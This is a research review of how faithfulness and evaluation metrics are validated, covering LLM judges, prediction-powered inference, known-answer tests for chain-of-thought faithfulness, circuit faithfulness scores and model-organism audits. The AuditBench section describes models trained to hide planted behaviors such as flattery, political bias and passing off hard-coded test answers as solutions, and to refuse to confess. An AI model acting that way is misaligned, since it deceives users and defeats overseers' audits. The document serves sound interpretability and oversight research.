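A surrogate that predicts outcomes among the patients in a trial may still fail to predict which treatments work. An individual-level surrogate is associated with the outcome across patients. With a trial-level surrogate, a treatment's average effect on the surrogate predicts its average effect on the outcome, and researchers need many trials to establish this. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to work by Buyse and colleagues in 2000.

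Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the distinction to companies that want to know whether a cheap offline evaluation can replace an experiment on users when they change an AI product. Schultzberg treats each product change as a trial and proves that neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. In every experiment, the change might affect users only through the quality that the evaluation measures, but a gain in that quality might help users in one experiment and annoy them in the next. Conversely, average effects on the evaluation and on users might match perfectly across experiments even if the two measurements are unrelated among individual users.

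For faithfulness metrics, the individual cases are chains of thought and the trials are changes to a model. An AUROC computed on one model's chains is evidence about individual cases. It can help someone decide which of those chains to distrust, but it doesn't show that the model becomes more faithful when a training method raises its average score. The training runs by Jia and colleagues are closer to the evidence needed to show that, although they covered only a handful of methods and mostly used verbalization in place of the truth.

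Even with more experiments, noise in the measured effects makes the observed correlation weaker than the correlation between the true effects. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true squared correlation is 0.6. Noise makes up 20% of the variance in the measured evaluation effects and 50% of the variance in the measured user effects, so the observed squared correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Researchers who know how noisy each measurement is can subtract the noise and recover the 0.6.

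Mixing different kinds of change can instead create a correlation that is absent within each kind. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of change. The evaluation and the outcome are unrelated within each class, but their squared correlation is 0.81 when the classes are combined. This can happen when one class has larger effects on both measures. Small prompt edits and full training runs might differ in this way, so a metric could look valid across both and still be useless for choosing between two training runs.

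An LLM judge can add a bias that more data won't remove, even though it makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a change raises the true share of good responses from 63% to 65%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version. If its sensitivity falls to 0.87 on the new version and its specificity stays the same, the share of responses it rates as good will fall by 0.25 points.

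Schultzberg tried the procedure on 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both were measured fairly precisely, but the squared correlation between the effects was only 0.023 after correcting for noise. At a 10% risk of choosing a worse headline, the procedure would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline still needed a real experiment. This shows that a precisely measured proxy can be nearly useless for a particular decision, though it is weak evidence against LLM judges in general, since clear headlines need not attract clicks.

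A proxy that passes such a test can also stop working later. If a company no longer runs experiments on changes that the evaluation approves, it will not notice when those changes stop helping users. Schultzberg recommends still running experiments on a random sample of approved changes.

### Combining a few gold labels with many cheap ones

Researchers who can afford only a few gold labels don't have to choose between them and the judge's. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over all cases and corrects it with the judge's average error on a random sample that has gold labels:

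estimate = average judge label (all cases) + average of (gold label − judge label) (gold cases)

In the earlier example, model A's score from the judge's labels was 46%. Those labels would be 14 points too low on average compared with gold labels, so the corrected estimate is 60%. For model B, the correction is −7.5 points, which gives 50%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

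A tuned version called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its labels are less informative:

estimate = average gold label + λ × [average judge label (all cases) − average judge label (gold cases)]

With λ = 0 this doesn't use the judge's labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. Suppose the true difference between models A and B is 10 points, and researchers have 50 random gold labels for each model and enough judge labels to make sampling error in the judge's averages negligible. The standard error of the estimated difference is then approximately as follows.

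| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 9.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 11.3 points |
| PPI | 8.0 points |
| PPI++, best λ | 7.2 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge, because it uses the gold labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and not to evaluate each model directly. PPI++ is as precise as using nearly twice as many gold labels without the judge, but even then, 50 labels per model are too few to establish a 10-point difference.

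Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compared PPI++ with the surrogate index, which uses the predictions without correcting them. On data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test that compared the two methods flagged the problem in only 11% of random splits of the data. PPI++ avoids this bias if the gold labels are a random sample, but it also needs enough cases of each kind. In a sample of 30,000 advertising users, few of whom bought anything, its 95% intervals contained the right answer 85% of the time.

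Researchers could also use PPI to validate a metric. The correlation between a metric and the truth depends on the average product of the metric's score and the true label, which PPI can estimate. The gold cases would have to be a random sample of the chains the metric will score, so researchers couldn't rely on specially built cases. If careful readers supplied the gold labels, PPI would estimate only how careful readers would label all the chains.

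### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Latent class models go further and try to estimate the judges' accuracy from their pattern of agreement alone. They treat the true label as an unobserved variable and assume that, once we know the true label, one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. If π is the share of chains that are truly faithful, three judges will all answer "faithful" with probability

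π Se₁ Se₂ Se₃ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

Similar equations hold for the other seven combinations of answers. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent, which is just enough to solve for the seven unknowns (π, three sensitivities and three specificities). No equation is left over to test whether the judges' mistakes are independent.

Suppose half the chains are faithful, and three judges each label 80% of both the faithful and the unfaithful chains correctly. If their mistakes were independent, any two judges would agree on 68% of chains. Now suppose they share some mistakes, perhaps because they all trust fluent writing, and any two agree on 82%. If the mistakes are equally common in both directions, a latent class model will fit these answers perfectly but estimate each judge's accuracy at 90%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, they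 will never disagree, and the model will estimate their accuracy at 100%.

A latent class model also doesn't identify which of its two classes is the faithful one. Swapping the classes and replacing each judge's accuracy with its error rate leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Analysts usually resolve this by assuming that most judges are better than chance. That is reasonable for many medical tests, but it excludes by assumption the possibility that every judge, or every metric, is worse than chance.

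Some models allow for shared mistakes, but they need more judges, further assumptions or some gold labels. Two judges with the same instructions are more likely to share mistakes than two sources that work differently, such as a judge that reads the text and an experiment that edits it.

A small number of gold labels would be especially useful on chains where all the judges agree. In the example with 82% agreement, the three judges are unanimous on 73% of chains. The latent class model implies that about 0.1% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong, but the real figure is between 3% and 15%, depending on how the judges' mistakes overlap. Checking 100 unanimous verdicts would usually be enough to show that the model's estimate is too low.

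## Can researchers create cases where the right answer is known?

Researchers can control how a model gets its answer, so that they know which explanation is true before anyone scores it. They then don't need judges or annotators to work out whether an explanation is faithful.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to grade metrics on such cases. A metric's diagnosticity is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations of the same output:

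D(F) = P(metric F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

This resembles the AUROC, but both explanations in a pair concern the same question and answer, so differences in difficulty or correctness can't influence the result.

Chan and colleagues studied explanations that give each word of a text an importance score. They noted that estimating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations whose order of faithfulness is already known, but there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. As a compromise, they paired scores from standard explanation methods with random numbers. The standard scores are very likely more faithful, because the methods compute them from the model's behavior. A few pairs in the wrong order have a limited effect on the estimate. If a metric's true diagnosticity is 0.80 and 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order, the estimate will be about 0.8 × 0.9 +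 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

On the language model BERT, the best metric rated the standard scores above random ones in 77% of pairs. It measures how far the probability of the model's prediction falls when the words scored as most important are removed. But random numbers are an easy comparison, and the test is partly circular because one of the methods that supplied the "faithful" scores ranks each word by how far the probability falls without it, which is nearly what this metric measures.

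### Editing a fact

Random words wouldn't pass for an explanation in prose. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead use two sensible explanations, one of which should be false of the model. They call the resulting score causal diagnosticity. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a question, such as whether Paris is the capital of France.
2. Edit one copy of the model to hold that the capital is Berlin, and another to hold that it is London. Both should now answer no.
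3. Write an explanation to match each edit.
4. Give both explanations to one copy, say the Berlin one, and score them with the metric.
5. Count how often the matching explanation gets the higher score.

With N pairs, the result is

D(F) = (1/N) Σ 1[F(matching explanation) > F(other explanation)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A metric that assigned random numbers would score 0.50.

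There are four tasks:

- Fact checking uses questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogy asks, for example, which country goes with Paris as Greece goes with Athens. One copy can reason from capitals. The other has a wrong capital for one of the countries, so it has to reason that Paris is merely a city in France.
- Object counting asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a copy that counts countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
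- Multi-hop reasoning needs several facts. One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. One copy holds that Genghis Khan had seven children and the other that he had eleven.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Five apply to chains of thought. Early Answering cuts off a third of the chain, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. All three give a higher score if the answer's probability changes more. Paraphrasing rewords the chain and gives a higher score if the probability changes less. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words matter to the answer and to the explanation. Each cell gives the result for Qwen, then for Gemma.

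| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
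| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing is the only metric that scores above 0.50 in every column, but the difference is significant in only five of its eight results. No metric was significantly better than chance at multi-hop reasoning, but that task has only 200 questions, so a metric would need to score about 0.575 to reach significance.

Filler Tokens has the best fact-checking score on Qwen and the worst on Gemma. It may go wrong because replacing either explanation with dots leaves nearly the same text, so the score depends on how far each explanation moves the model from the answer it would give anyway. Suppose the Berlin copy answers no with probability 0.95 when it sees dots. The matching explanation might raise this to 0.97, while the London explanation, which contradicts what the copy holds, might lower it to 0.85. The false explanation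 would then get the higher score, because it changes the probability by 0.10 rather than 0.02. Step-removal scores have a similar weakness, since they also penalize a reasoning chain that the model doesn't need.

Zaman and Srivastava also compared these continuous scores with yes-or-no versions, which only record whether the answer changed. On fact checking with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.008 instead of 0.824, and Paraphrasing scored 0.278 instead of 0.561. They conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which count as failures. If each explanation were marked yes or no by a coin toss, the right one would rank higher in a quarter of pairs, the wrong one would rank higher in a quarter, and the rest would tie. Chance for a yes-or-no metric is therefore at most 0.25, slightly below the 0.278 for Paraphrasing. Counting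 a tie as half a success, as the AUROC does, would make the comparison fairer, but a metric that produces ties on most pairs is still little help in choosing between explanations.

### Does the edited model use the edited fact?

The labels are right only if the model uses the edited fact in its reasoning. In the main results, "editing" means stating the new fact in the prompt and asking the model to use it. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether this worked by measuring perplexity, which is lower for text the model assigns a higher probability. If the edit worked, the explanation that matches it should have the lower perplexity. This was true in nearly all the fact-checking cases but in fewer than half of the analogies, probably because those edits contradict well-known capitals. CC-SHAP's extreme results on analogies, 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, may therefore reflect failed edits more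 than the quality of the metric.

Passing the check is weak evidence too. A sentence that repeats a fact from the prompt will be unsurprising even if the model doesn't use that fact to answer. In the fact-checking task, the answer is better evidence, because a model that didn't use the edit would answer that Paris is the capital. The other tasks don't provide this evidence, because their edits are designed to leave the answer unchanged. A model could count the fruits using its ordinary knowledge, which would make the supposedly false explanation true. If it used its ordinary knowledge in the Genghis Khan example, neither explanation would be true.

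Researchers could test this with a further edit, telling the model that Genghis Khan had only two children. If its answer doesn't change to no, the model is probably not using the number of children, and researchers should drop the question from the test set.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into the model's weights. They report that the metrics' scores under the two editing methods correlate at 0.91 for fact checking, 0.90 for analogies and 0.96 for object counting, and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. However, two of the metrics give yes-or-no verdicts and score almost zero under both methods, which raises the correlations. Without those two, the published scores give correlations of −0.37, 0.89 and 0.15. These figures are rough because each rests on six results, but they suggest that the choice can matter a lot. For example,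 the Filler Tokens score on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459 when the new fact was in the weights instead of the prompt.

### Hints that flip an answer

Researchers can use a hint to create a label without changing the model's beliefs. Angdembay and colleagues used such labels to check the inversion of the step-removal score. They counted a chain as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer from wrong to correct and the chain never mentioned the hint. This gave 185 unfaithful chains from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics questions. They rejected only three chains for mentioning the hint.

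Even when a question has such a label, the model may be able to solve it without help. Language models usually sample their answers at random from a range of possible ones, so a model may answer wrongly once and correctly the next time. Llama solved 59% of these questions on another try without the hint. It failed both of two further attempts on only 47 of its 185 questions, and Qwen failed both on 20 of its 70.

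Suppose a model solves a question 59% of the time whether or not it sees the hint. It will still be wrong on the first attempt and right on the second in 0.41 × 0.59 = 24% of cases, and each of those chains would be labeled unfaithful even though the hint had no effect. The label therefore means that one sampled answer differed from another, and it doesn't apply to the question or to other chains the model might write for it.

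Sampling each question many times, as Ivanova and colleagues did, would still not show which chains the hint influenced. Angdembay and colleagues did not use the same random numbers with and without the hint. Doing so would remove some of the chance differences between chains, but not all, because one different word early in a chain can change everything after it.

### Planting a hidden behavior

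Researchers can also train a behavior into a model and test whether diagnostic tools find it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or presenting hard-coded test answers as real solutions. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination of behavior and methods, 56 in total.

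An investigator, itself a language model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue many fragments of text and did not examine its internals.

White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activations, helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations instead of documents. On models that received the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

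These rates depend on the investigator as well as the tool. In the model that hard-coded test answers, one tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Training can also teach models behaviors that researchers didn't intend. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a data error had taught some models to invent the user's next message, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

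In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make the gold label more exact by training 720 small models to follow known rules, such as deciding whether to buy a car based on one to four of its ten attributes. Some models learned to state the true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to state a false rule based on other attributes. Another language model then received ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions.

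When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and most other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. A tool can therefore look useful on a planted behavior that the model would have revealed if asked. The labels specify exactly which attributes decide the output, but Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the network represents the rule as a decision tree.

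The way researchers plant a behavior also affects whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used. One tool they tested, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk from another model's outputs. The right answer was equally certain in both groups, so a detection rate from one group is little guide to how the tool would do on a model trained differently.

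Damage from training may account for some of the variation. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models from the same project with the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a network into words. The quirk showed more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore fail to reveal a planted behavior because the training had harmed the model in other ways.

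### Does success on built cases carry over?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviors that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, it did so in 1 of 30.

They then asked a language model to predict the effects of many such edits, with and without three white-box tools that had helped to find planted behaviors. None of the tools improved its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behavior often shows up as a concept that has no place in the conversation, which is easy to spot. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, and the tool has to identify which part matters. The tasks also differ, so a tool might help someone guess an unknown behavior without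 helping them predict the effect of a particular edit.

Angdembay and colleagues tested chains of thought more directly. Besides the hint flips, they had models either solve a mathematics problem by themselves or write convincing steps leading to a correct answer they were given, which is called an instructed rationalization. To distinguish the two kinds of chain, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes did better than chance in all seven models, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.79.

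The next step was to apply probes trained on built cases to the human-labeled chains from *FaithCoT-Bench*, keeping correct and wrong answers separate.

| Probe trained on | Human-labeled chains | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalizations | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed rationalizations | Correct answers | 0.557 (p = 0.116) | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |
| Hint flips | Wrong answers | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.484 (p = 0.741) |
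| Hint flips | Correct answers | 0.555 (p = 0.108) | 0.425 (p = 0.930) |

Each AUROC is an average over probes for every layer of the network, so it can't benefit from picking the best layer afterwards. The p-values come from repeating the analysis with shuffled labels. Instructed rationalizations did not transfer significantly to either group. Hint flips transferred in one of four cases. Angdembay and colleagues had chosen the two tests on wrong answers in advance, and Llama's result remained significant after correction for running both (p = 0.034).

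They also tested some simpler explanations for the 0.616. A probe that saw only the questions partly separated the hint flips from the other chains, with an AUROC of 0.646, perhaps because the flips came from harder questions. It scored 0.413 on the human-labeled chains, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the transfer. A classifier trained on the chains' text scored 0.476. Neither control rules out that the original probe detects a loss of confidence that develops as the model works through a problem.

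To reduce the effect of chance on the labels, the researchers repeated the test on only the 47 flips whose questions Llama had failed on both further attempts. The AUROC was similar at 0.596, but with so few chains it was no longer significant (p = 0.078). For Qwen, the equivalent set had 20 chains and the AUROC was 0.494.

The samples of human-labeled chains are also small. Llama's result comes from 144 chains with wrong answers, which gives a single probe's AUROC a standard error of about 0.05. Only 26 of its chains with correct answers were unfaithful, so the difference between 0.616 and 0.555 could easily be chance. The pattern also changed with the source of the hints. When the hint flips came from logic questions, the probes transferred for Qwen (0.553, p = 0.046) but not for Llama. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

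Angdembay and colleagues conclude that instructed rationalizations, the tidiest construction, were the least valid stand-in for natural unfaithfulness. That is a reasonable warning for anyone who trains a detector on them, but it depends on the human labels being correct. The annotators looked for visible flaws such as skipped steps, and a model that knows the answer in advance can write a derivation without any. The probes may have failed to transfer because instructed rationalizations are artificial, or because the annotators could not recognize a good rationalization. Testing which explanation is right would require natural reasoning chains labeled by intervention rather than by reading.

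## Can a circuit's faithfulness score prefer the worse circuit?

Researchers can build known-answer tests for circuits as well as for explanations in words. They can also run a proposed circuit without the rest of the model and see what it outputs, which they can't do with a chain of thought. Geng and colleagues did this to test whether the usual faithfulness score is higher for the better of two circuits. It is sometimes higher for the worse one, and how often depends heavily on what replaces the rest of the model.

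### How researchers score a circuit

A language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit for this task, researchers run the model on the prompt, keep the signals on the circuit's connections, and replace the signals on all the others. Three replacements are common:

- Resampling takes the signals that the same connections carried on a different prompt, the donor, which might be a similar sentence with three other names.
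- Mean replacement uses each connection's average signal over many prompts.
- Zero replacement sets the signals to zero.

The score then compares the circuit's output with the intact model's. Geng and colleagues mainly use the KL divergence between the two output distributions, averaged over prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

F = −average of D(p_model ‖ p_circuit)

A perfect circuit scores 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the same divergence, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a ratio:

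faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(everything replaced)] / [m(model) − m(everything replaced)]

Here m measures performance, such as how strongly the output favors "Mary" over "John". A ratio of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the model.

Replacing the outside signals can also change what the circuit computes, because some of those signals feed into components that the circuit keeps. Suppose a component adds two incoming signals and passes on whatever exceeds 5. In the intact model, a connection inside the circuit supplies 4 and a connection outside it supplies 3, so the component passes on 2. If the outside signal is 3 on every prompt, resampling and mean replacement leave the result at 2, but zero replacement lowers the sum to 4 and the component passes on nothing. If the outside signal varies and is 6 on the donor prompt, resampling makes the component pass on 5. Geng and colleagues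 call this change in computation context distortion, and it occurs even though the circuit's connections stay the same.

### Early signs that the replacement matters

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored a well-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2, a small language model. The researchers who found the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied whether they replaced whole components or single connections, whether the replacement values were means or resampled, and which word positions they replaced. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Even with the method fixed, a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, because the score is divided by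 that preference.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny model compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of the model's connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling leaves this signal intact and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zeros destroys it, so under that test the connection has to be included. An earlier study had graded three automatic discovery methods, all based on resampling, against the circuit needed under zeros, and none of them fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then graded all three against the circuit needed under resampling, and all three recovered it perfectly.

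The replacement therefore changed the ranking of the methods, but it produced a tie rather than a new winner. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports a later comparison on the name task in which the winner did change. Three related methods tied for first place with scores of 1.00 when the signals outside the circuit came from another prompt. When those signals were set to zero, the same three scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22, and a different method, CD-T, came first with 1.00. Each method was run only once.

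Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. Zeros suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while means suit one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between names. On this view, two replacements can give different results without either being wrong.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

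Circuits can easily beat random ones, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where all 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Choosing between two plausible circuits is harder, and Geng and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks. Four of the tasks use pretrained models with published circuits: the name task, completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation, and predicting acronyms.

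The other ten use models that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built for *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small models with known circuits. They start from a program and assign each of its steps to a component of the model. During training, they copy a component's activation from one input to another, make the matching swap in the program, and penalize the model if the two outputs differ. They also swap activations in components outside the circuit and penalize any change in the output, to keep the computation inside the circuit.

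Geng and colleagues took each task's reference circuit, removed some of its connections and added equally many from outside. For the acronym task, they swapped whole components instead. The edits ranged from a single swap to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions for each edit size. They used no search method, and neither circuit in a pair could score higher by being larger.

They scored every circuit on 100 prompts, using each of the three replacements. To decide which circuit was really better, they ran them all on 100 new prompts with three donors each and counted how often each circuit gave the intact model's answer. For Greater-Than, they counted how often the predicted year was late enough. They always used resampling for this count. If Q is the resulting percentage, the score misranks a pair when

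Q(better) > Q(worse) but F(worse) > F(better)

The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the KL score misranked in the pretrained models.

| Task | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the faithfulness score under zero ablation is slightly worse than chance, since a coin toss would misrank at most half the pairs. On two of the *InterpBench* tasks, it misranked 70% of pairs, so its ranking there is clearly inverted. Under resampling, it misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs on the *InterpBench* tasks, depending on the task.

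Other scoring formulas don't reliably help. Geng and colleagues also tried the gap between right and wrong answers, measured in the model's raw scores and in probabilities. With zero ablation, these two measures misranked 79% and 74% of pairs on the name task, far more than the KL score. On Greater-Than, they misranked 25% and 30%, far fewer than the KL score.

The problem also occurs among circuits that researchers would have to choose between. Geng and colleagues ran four automatic discovery methods on the pretrained models and compared circuits from the same method under resampling. The KL score misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep, and 20.6% for ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time. For EAP and EAP-IG, which estimate each connection's importance from gradients, the rates were 15.9% and 24.4%.

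### One misranked pair in numbers

Geng and colleagues give one example for each pretrained task, picked by a fixed rule and not for its size. On the name task, the two circuits had 963 connections each, and at least one circuit had 193 swapped. Under mean replacement, the circuit with the lower Q, by 0.33 percentage points or one answer in 300, had the better score by 0.206 nats.

The gap between two KL scores is the average of ln(p_worse / p_better) over the words the intact model might produce, weighted by how likely the model is to produce them. Since e^0.206 is 1.23, the "worse" circuit gave those words about 23% more probability (as a geometric average), but it lost one answer in 300. On balance, it would be reasonable to say that the score ranked the two circuits correctly.

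An invented case shows how the two measures come apart. The intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives 0.48 and 0.52, and circuit B gives 0.95 and 0.05. Their divergences from the model are

A: 0.55 ln(0.55/0.48) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.52) = 0.075 − 0.065 = 0.010 nats

B: 0.55 ln(0.55/0.95) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.05) = −0.301 + 0.989 = 0.688 nats

Ranking A above B counts as a misranking because B gives the model's answer and A doesn't. But the model was nearly undecided, and A's output is much closer to the model's than B's is. In the pretrained models, the KL score also covers the whole vocabulary, so words that are never the answer can worsen a circuit's score.

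Some reversals are much harder to justify. In one pair on the acronym task, the faithfulness score under zero ablation was better for the circuit that matched the model's answers 66 percentage points less often than the other.

### How many of the reversals are costly?

Geng and colleagues publish counts that can be used to separate the serious reversals from the trivial ones. The figures are shares of all pairs in the four pretrained tasks.

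| Circuits | Replacement | Misranked | Misranked, losing 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by hand | Resampling | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Edited by hand | Means | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Edited by hand | Zeros | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| From discovery methods | Resampling | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| From discovery methods | Means | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| From discovery methods | Zeros | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Under resampling, a large reversal occurs in about 1 pair in 150 for both kinds of circuit. The discovery methods have a higher overall reversal rate partly because a good method returns many circuits of nearly equal quality. On Greater-Than, for example, the circuits from EAP-IG average 99.7%. In half of the reversals among discovery outputs, the two circuits differ by 0.67 points or less, which on the name task is two answers in 300. A difference that small might well change direction on another hundred prompts,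 and Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when calculating these rates.

The figures for zeros and means have a different weakness, because they compare a score under one replacement with behavior under another. The 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore partly measures how much results under zeros and resampling differ. If Geng and colleagues had counted answers under zeros, the score under zeros might have looked good and the score under resampling bad. No way of counting is neutral, because a circuit can't run without some value on its missing connections.

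There are still reasons to trust resampling more. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit discovery, cite the argument that it only gives a component values that the component really takes. The *InterpBench* models also favor resampling by design. Gupta and colleagues trained the components outside the circuit so that swapping in activations from another input would not change the answer, but those components could still make a constant contribution. When the researchers replaced activations with means, only the circuit's components affected the output, but other components did too when they used zeros. The very high misranking rates under zeros in these models may therefore come from removing a contribution the models need, and they are weak evidence about scores that use resampling.

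The resampling results avoid this problem because the score and the count use the same replacement. They support the modest conclusion that the KL score is sometimes better for a circuit that answers less like the model, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. The evidence that a circuit's rank depends on the replacement is much stronger.

### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals to test whether context distortion causes the wrong rankings. They selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery outputs: 50 under resampling, 25 under means and 25 under zeros. In each pair, the worse circuit had to lose at least 0.5 points, and the reversal had to appear on both sets of prompts.

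For each prompt, they recorded the intact model's signals, then restored them on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the other replacements in place. They grouped the connections by receiving component and tried ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A case counted as repaired if any one selection made the score favor the better circuit on both sets of prompts.

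This worked in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 under resampling. In 60 cases it worked at the smallest size, where a typical successful selection restored one component's inputs, over 17 connections.

Because the cases were carefully selected, the 96% doesn't apply to misranked pairs in general. The number of attempts is a bigger concern. If each restoration put the two circuits in a random order, ten attempts would produce the right order at least once 99.9% of the time. Attempts on the same pair aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but it could still be high. The second set of prompts guards against reversals that hold only on the prompts used in the search, but with so many attempts, the search could still find a reversal that holds on both sets and is unrelated to which circuit is better.

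Researchers could settle this by running the same search on pairs that the score already ranks correctly and counting how often restoring signals makes the ranking wrong. If that happened about as often as restoring signals corrects a wrong ranking, the experiment would show only that rankings are easy to disturb. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. Their result is good evidence that signals from outside a circuit can determine how it ranks, but weaker evidence that the original signals specifically favor the better circuit.

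### Does matching the model's behavior identify the mechanism?

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism. The *InterpBench* tasks can be used to test this because the mechanism is known. On one task, the known circuit matched the model's answers 97.3% of the time, while circuits with three-quarters of its connections randomly swapped still matched them 90.2% of the time.

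On another task, the known circuit reached 97.8%, while EAP-IG found circuits of the same size that all reached 100%. The EAP-IG circuits may still contain the mechanism. Geng and colleagues counted all 177 outgoing connections of the known circuit's components as part of it, but only 14 correspond to links in the original program. An EAP-IG circuit could keep those 14 and replace some of the others with more useful connections.

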